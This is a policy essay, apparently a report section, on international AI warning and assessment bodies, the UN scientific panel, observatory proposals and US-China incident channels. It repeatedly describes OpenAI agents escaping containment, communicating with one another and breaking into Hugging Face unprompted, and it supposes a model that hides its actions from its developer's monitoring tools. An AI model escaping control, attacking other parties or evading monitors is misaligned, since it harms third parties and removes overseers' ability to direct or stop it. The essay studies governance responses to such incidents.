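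Langan Riekhof and Lin want governments both to reduce surprise and to make society better able to adapt to it. Every weakness in the comparison with military surprise strengthens their case for adaptation. If companies miss signals, experts disagree and nobody can calibrate the indicators, a warning body will often be late or wrong. A water plant that can run its pumps by hand is safer whichever AI model finds a flaw in its controllers, and it is also safer against human attackers and storms. The COVID-19 pandemic offers some support too, since the Independent Panel judged some countries' practised health systems much more favourably than the international alarm.

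Resilience has limits too. A country has too many pumps, hospitals and laboratories to strengthen them all at once, and warning helps it decide which to strengthen first. A society might also be unable to recover from some harms, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control, although Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not assume that automating AI research would lead to superintelligence. Budgets give little reason to choose between warning and resilience, because a CAISI with $100 million a year would still cost very little compared with repairing the country's infrastructure.

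A warning body could also promote resilience by listing in each assessment what would limit the damage if the forecast were wrong or too late. In the water example, the council could recommend manual controls at its first meeting, before anyone knew whether the model worked on current equipment.

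## International AI observatories and scientific panels

Even a well-designed American warning body would learn little about AI companies in China, or in any country whose government doesn't share such information. Several international bodies already study AI risks, and governments and the UN proposed more in late 2026. Most of these bodies assess risks rather than warn of them.

An assessment is a public account of what experts know about a subject. It usually takes months because many people review the text and the authors want as much agreement as they can get. A warning goes quickly to someone who can act, often confidentially and before the evidence is complete. For example, climate scientists make an assessment when they report that hurricanes are becoming more intense, while a forecaster gives a warning when she tells a mayor that a hurricane will arrive on Thursday.

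Giving assessment and warning to one body could let them share data and experts, but the reviews that make an assessment trustworthy would delay a warning. Reviewers might also remove the warning's most uncertain parts, which can be the most important. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that governments need good evidence to make sensible AI policy, but may lose the chance to act if they wait until that evidence is conclusive.

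### The existing bodies

| Body | Task | Members | Access to company data | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | About 100 experts, advised by more than 30 countries and international organisations | Published work and what companies volunteer | Yearly, with shorter updates |
| UN scientific panel | Assess the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | 40 experts | No right to it | Yearly, with briefs in between |
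| OECD incident monitor | Record harmful and potentially harmful events | OECD staff, using automated collection | Mostly news reports | Continuous, once an event is public |
| Network of national AI institutes | Compare and improve methods of testing AI | Government bodies from nine countries and the EU at its launch | Some members test models by agreement | Months for a joint exercise |

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks. Governments comment on drafts but cannot veto the text. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The writers found that a yearly report could not keep up with the field, so they issued two short updates that autumn, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. The second full edition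 followed in February 2026.

The Report has already supported something close to a strategic warning. At a public session on 20 February 2026, Bengio identified a growing risk from AI agents that run for long periods, have access to passwords and the internet, and interact with one another (dig.watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). Less than five months later, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Bengio had correctly described the kind of danger, without naming a company or a date, but nobody who heard him had a duty to respond.

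The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to collect and sort news reports from around the world. The OECD calls an event an "incident" if it caused harm and a "hazard" if it plausibly could have. Including hazards makes the monitor more useful for warning than a list of accidents. In 2025 the OECD also published a common format for describing incidents, which would help if countries ever exchanged reports. But the monitor can record an event only after journalists learn of it. It could not have picked up the Hugging Face break-in until Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and it could not have picked up the earlier trouble inside OpenAI at all.

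The network of national institutes, which does not include China, began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name a year later to emphasise measurement and evaluation. The American and British members test some unreleased models, and through them the network has closer access to companies' confidential information than the other three bodies. Its joint exercises have mostly examined how to test models consistently, for example in different languages. No published rule requires a member that gets an alarming result to tell the others.

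### What the UN panel has published

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must analyse "existing research", produce one report a year and avoid telling governments what to do. They may write shorter briefs when they think it necessary. The resolution gives the panel no right to company data and no budget of its own. The UN must support it from "existing resources" and voluntary donations.

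The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, covering seven fields, from economics to child safety. The panel's main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It wrote the report for a UN conference in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Four days after the conference was due to end, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The panel's first brief was about that break-in. It was released on 21 September, exactly two months after OpenAI told the public. By then the companies had stopped the attack, so the brief assessed a past event. It was quick for a scientific panel, and the timing made it easier to reach world leaders, who were in New York for the General Assembly. Two days later Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, attended a Security Council meeting on AI.

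In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio listed three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to a loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It did not estimate how likely a severe case was or when one might happen, but it argued that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones.

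The panel's summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* also contains the best argument for an international warning body, which is that "no single organisation or country sees enough incidents" to recognise every emerging pattern. The panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar problems, but it did not recommend a body to bring the incidents together and left the choice to governments.

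Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models, and neglected established ways of holding companies liable. They also ask why the panel chose this case over other incidents, and complain that outsiders can't see how the panel works.

The panel had partly anticipated the first objection by naming the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its press release. The two explanations are also compatible. OpenAI's weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company when nobody had told them to. The question about the choice of case is harder to answer. A body that picks its subjects without published criteria can miss a less famous incident that matters more, and when it doesn't mention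 a danger, readers can't tell whether it found nothing or never looked.

### Proposals for an observatory

In 2023 Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed a permanent body in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory*, which the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs published. The observatory would not regulate anyone. It would keep:

- a standard database of incidents around the world;
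- a register of the most important AI systems;
- shared figures on spending, uses and where the work takes place.

Working groups would study AI's effects in particular fields, and the observatory would offer governments policy options and publish an annual report on the state of AI.

Most of this is assessment, although the database and the register could support warning. An analyst could use the register to see which systems share a component, and so which others to ask about when one has a fault. But somebody would still have to read the new database entries each day, decide whether they fit together and call a minister, and more of the proposal is about collecting facts than about that job.

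Another 2023 proposal, for an International Panel on AI Safety, came from a group that included the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and Dario Amodei, as well as Philip Zelikow, former executive director of the 9/11 Commission. They modeled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC): experts would regularly and independently evaluate the state of AI, and governments would decide policy. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), by Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues, argued that one panel could not satisfy everybody. It favored a broad UN process alongside a narrower scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Roughly that arrangement now exists, and both parts of it are assessments.

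### What the climate panel's model gives and costs

The IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988, assesses published research and does none of its own. Scientists write the assessments, and 195 member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so a government cannot easily dispute a sentence later in negotiations. The first assessment appeared in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later.

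A shared baseline of this kind would help AI warning too. Cold War analysts had to know what was normal for the Soviet navy before they could recognise anything unusual. If governments agreed on what current models can do and how often they evade controls, an official who received an alarming report could judge how unusual it was.

The IPCC's process is slow and cautious. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that each IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. If an AI panel kept that pace, its latest assessment in December 2026 could date from December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. Even the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments requested in December 2015, did not appear until October 2018.

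Line-by-line approval resembles the rule under which every judge must agree before an alarm goes out. Suppose each of the 195 governments had a 1% chance of blocking a given sentence, independently of the others. The sentence would be approved about 14% of the time (0.99¹⁹⁵). Governments usually bargain over the wording instead of deleting a sentence, so more sentences survive than this, but often in a milder form. Losing or softening a disputed sentence is tolerable in a summary of settled science, but in a warning that sentence may be the most important one.

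Climate science also differs from AI in who holds the evidence. Public agencies and universities measure most of the world's temperatures and publish the results. A few companies hold many of the most important facts about frontier models, so a panel limited to published research has a serious gap in its evidence.

The UN panel avoids most of the delay because it reports yearly and, according to its press release, the UN does not review or approve its findings. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel, while richer countries opposed any such influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would set its own rules. This explains some of the opacity critics now complain about.

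Oweke also points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Those four may understand unreleased systems better than their colleagues do, but their employers have a stake in the panel's conclusions.

Independence lets the panel report faster and probably more frankly, but governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved. That trade-off is reasonable for warning, because a late or diluted warning is of little use. The IPCC's slower process of government approval may be worth the delay when the aim is to agree on common rules.

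### Diplomacy in late 2026

The initiative closest to warning is a channel between the United States and China. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept the dispute over chip exports out of the proposal. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on it that week, and both governments promised a "bilateral communication channel" in almost the same sentence, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

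Neither government explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In November, Bessent said the two countries would also exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) that, as of 17 November, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

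Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

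Three other initiatives followed within weeks. The Next Web described the first in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), Al Jazeera described the second in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), and the British prime minister's office announced the third in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

| Initiative | Who is involved | What it would do about incidents | Status on 5 December 2026 |
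|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel, agreed in September | The two governments | Carry alerts about serious incidents | Agreed, with no public sign that it is working |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Share alerts about serious incidents | Signed, without deadlines or common risk limits |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | All UN members | Manage AI risks under a global framework with independent oversight | A request to governments, to complete within a year |
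| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Britain, which will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 | Disclose risks and incidents, with independent checks | A proposal |

None of the four is known to have carried a warning. Companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, so an alert could in principle come straight from the developer that noticed the problem, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Manchester Compact could reach further because the G20 includes the United States and China, but it would need the agreement of a president who had just spoken against global rules.

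### The international bodies and the five-part test

| What a responsible office needs | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | OECD monitor | Network of institutes | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to all relevant information | Gap: mainly published research | Gap: no right to company data | Gap: mainly news | Partial: some members test unreleased models | Gap: only what the other side sends |
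| A duty to judge it | Partial: judges the state of research | Partial: yearly, and by choice in between | Gap: records and sorts events | Gap: compares methods of testing | Gap: carries messages |
| Power to ask for more | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap: developers can decline | Gap: no published right to an answer |
| A route to a decision-maker | Partial: governments receive each edition | Partial: regular access to the General Assembly | Partial: officials can consult it | Partial: each member has its own government | Partial: links two governments, but no named recipients |
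| Answering for failure | Partial: named writers | Partial: the General Assembly can reconsider its mandate | Gap | Gap | Gap |

None of these bodies can compel anyone to provide more information. Governments did not create the first four to give warnings, so lacking this power is not a failing in them. It would become a problem if officials assumed that, because these bodies exist, someone was watching for danger. In 1973 the Israeli army made few plans for a surprise attack because it trusted Aman, Israel's military intelligence agency, to warn of one.

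These bodies' opinions are also not fully independent of one another. Bengio chairs one scientific body and co-chairs the other. The UN panel's brief relied on disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research, and the next International AI Safety Report will probably draw on the same documents. If OpenAI's own monitoring missed part of what its agents did, METR and both panels could miss it too. A member institute that ran its own tests on a similar model would add more than another panel reading the same documents.

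### Would rivals share a warning about their own developers?

A government will sometimes warn a rival out of self-interest. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company and begin damaging a Chinese bank's computers. The Chinese government might think the US government was attacking. US officials would have good reason to say quickly that it was an accident and explain how to block the agents, even if this embarrassed the company. President Johnson used the new hotline to Moscow for a similar purpose in 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, he told Soviet leaders that the US aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. A 1971 agreement then required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war.

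A danger that has not left the laboratory is a harder case. Suppose a Chinese developer finds that its newest model can hide its actions from all of the company's monitoring tools. A warning would help American developers but would also reveal how advanced the model was. If Chinese officials think there is a 10% chance of the same failure causing a disaster in America that also harms China, and that a warning would halve that chance, then warning is worthwhile only if the disaster would harm China at least 20 times as much as the disclosure would. Describing the failure without the method behind the model might cut the harm from disclosure by three quarters, and the disaster would then have to harm China only five times as much as full disclosure would.

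Fear of punishment also discourages reporting. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other governments banned travellers from the region within days. A country that expected new export controls or a propaganda campaign after reporting an AI incident would have a similar reason to keep quiet. Moran's bill would stop regulators from using a company's report to punish it for the incident, and the two governments could promise each other similar protection.

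Rivals must also believe the warnings they receive. Beijing could easily dismiss an American warning that a promising training method is dangerous, since it might be a trick to slow Chinese companies down. Grabo's argument about costly preparations applies here. An admission that one's own model escaped is more credible than an accusation about someone else's, because the admission is embarrassing and reveals information.

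After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had negotiated a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. They could be fairly confident of catching a state that kept quiet, because radiation crosses borders and instruments can measure it. A dangerous test result inside an AI company leaves no such trace abroad, so compliance with a duty to report it would be much harder to verify.

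Aviation has a system that makes reporting less risky for the people who report. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of near misses from American pilots and removed their names before sharing the lessons, and the regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. A neutral body could do the same for AI developers in several countries. Removing names would protect developers less than it protects pilots, who number in the thousands, because only a handful of companies could have produced the most advanced models. The source of a near miss involving ordinary agents would be easier to hide, so the body could start with those.

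Washington and Beijing could make their channel more useful without revealing secrets. They could name the offices at each end, agree on a few types of incident that always require a message, and exchange a weekly test message so that people on both sides know that the line works and who is at the other end. But Washington could pass on an alert only after learning of an incident, and no federal law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.
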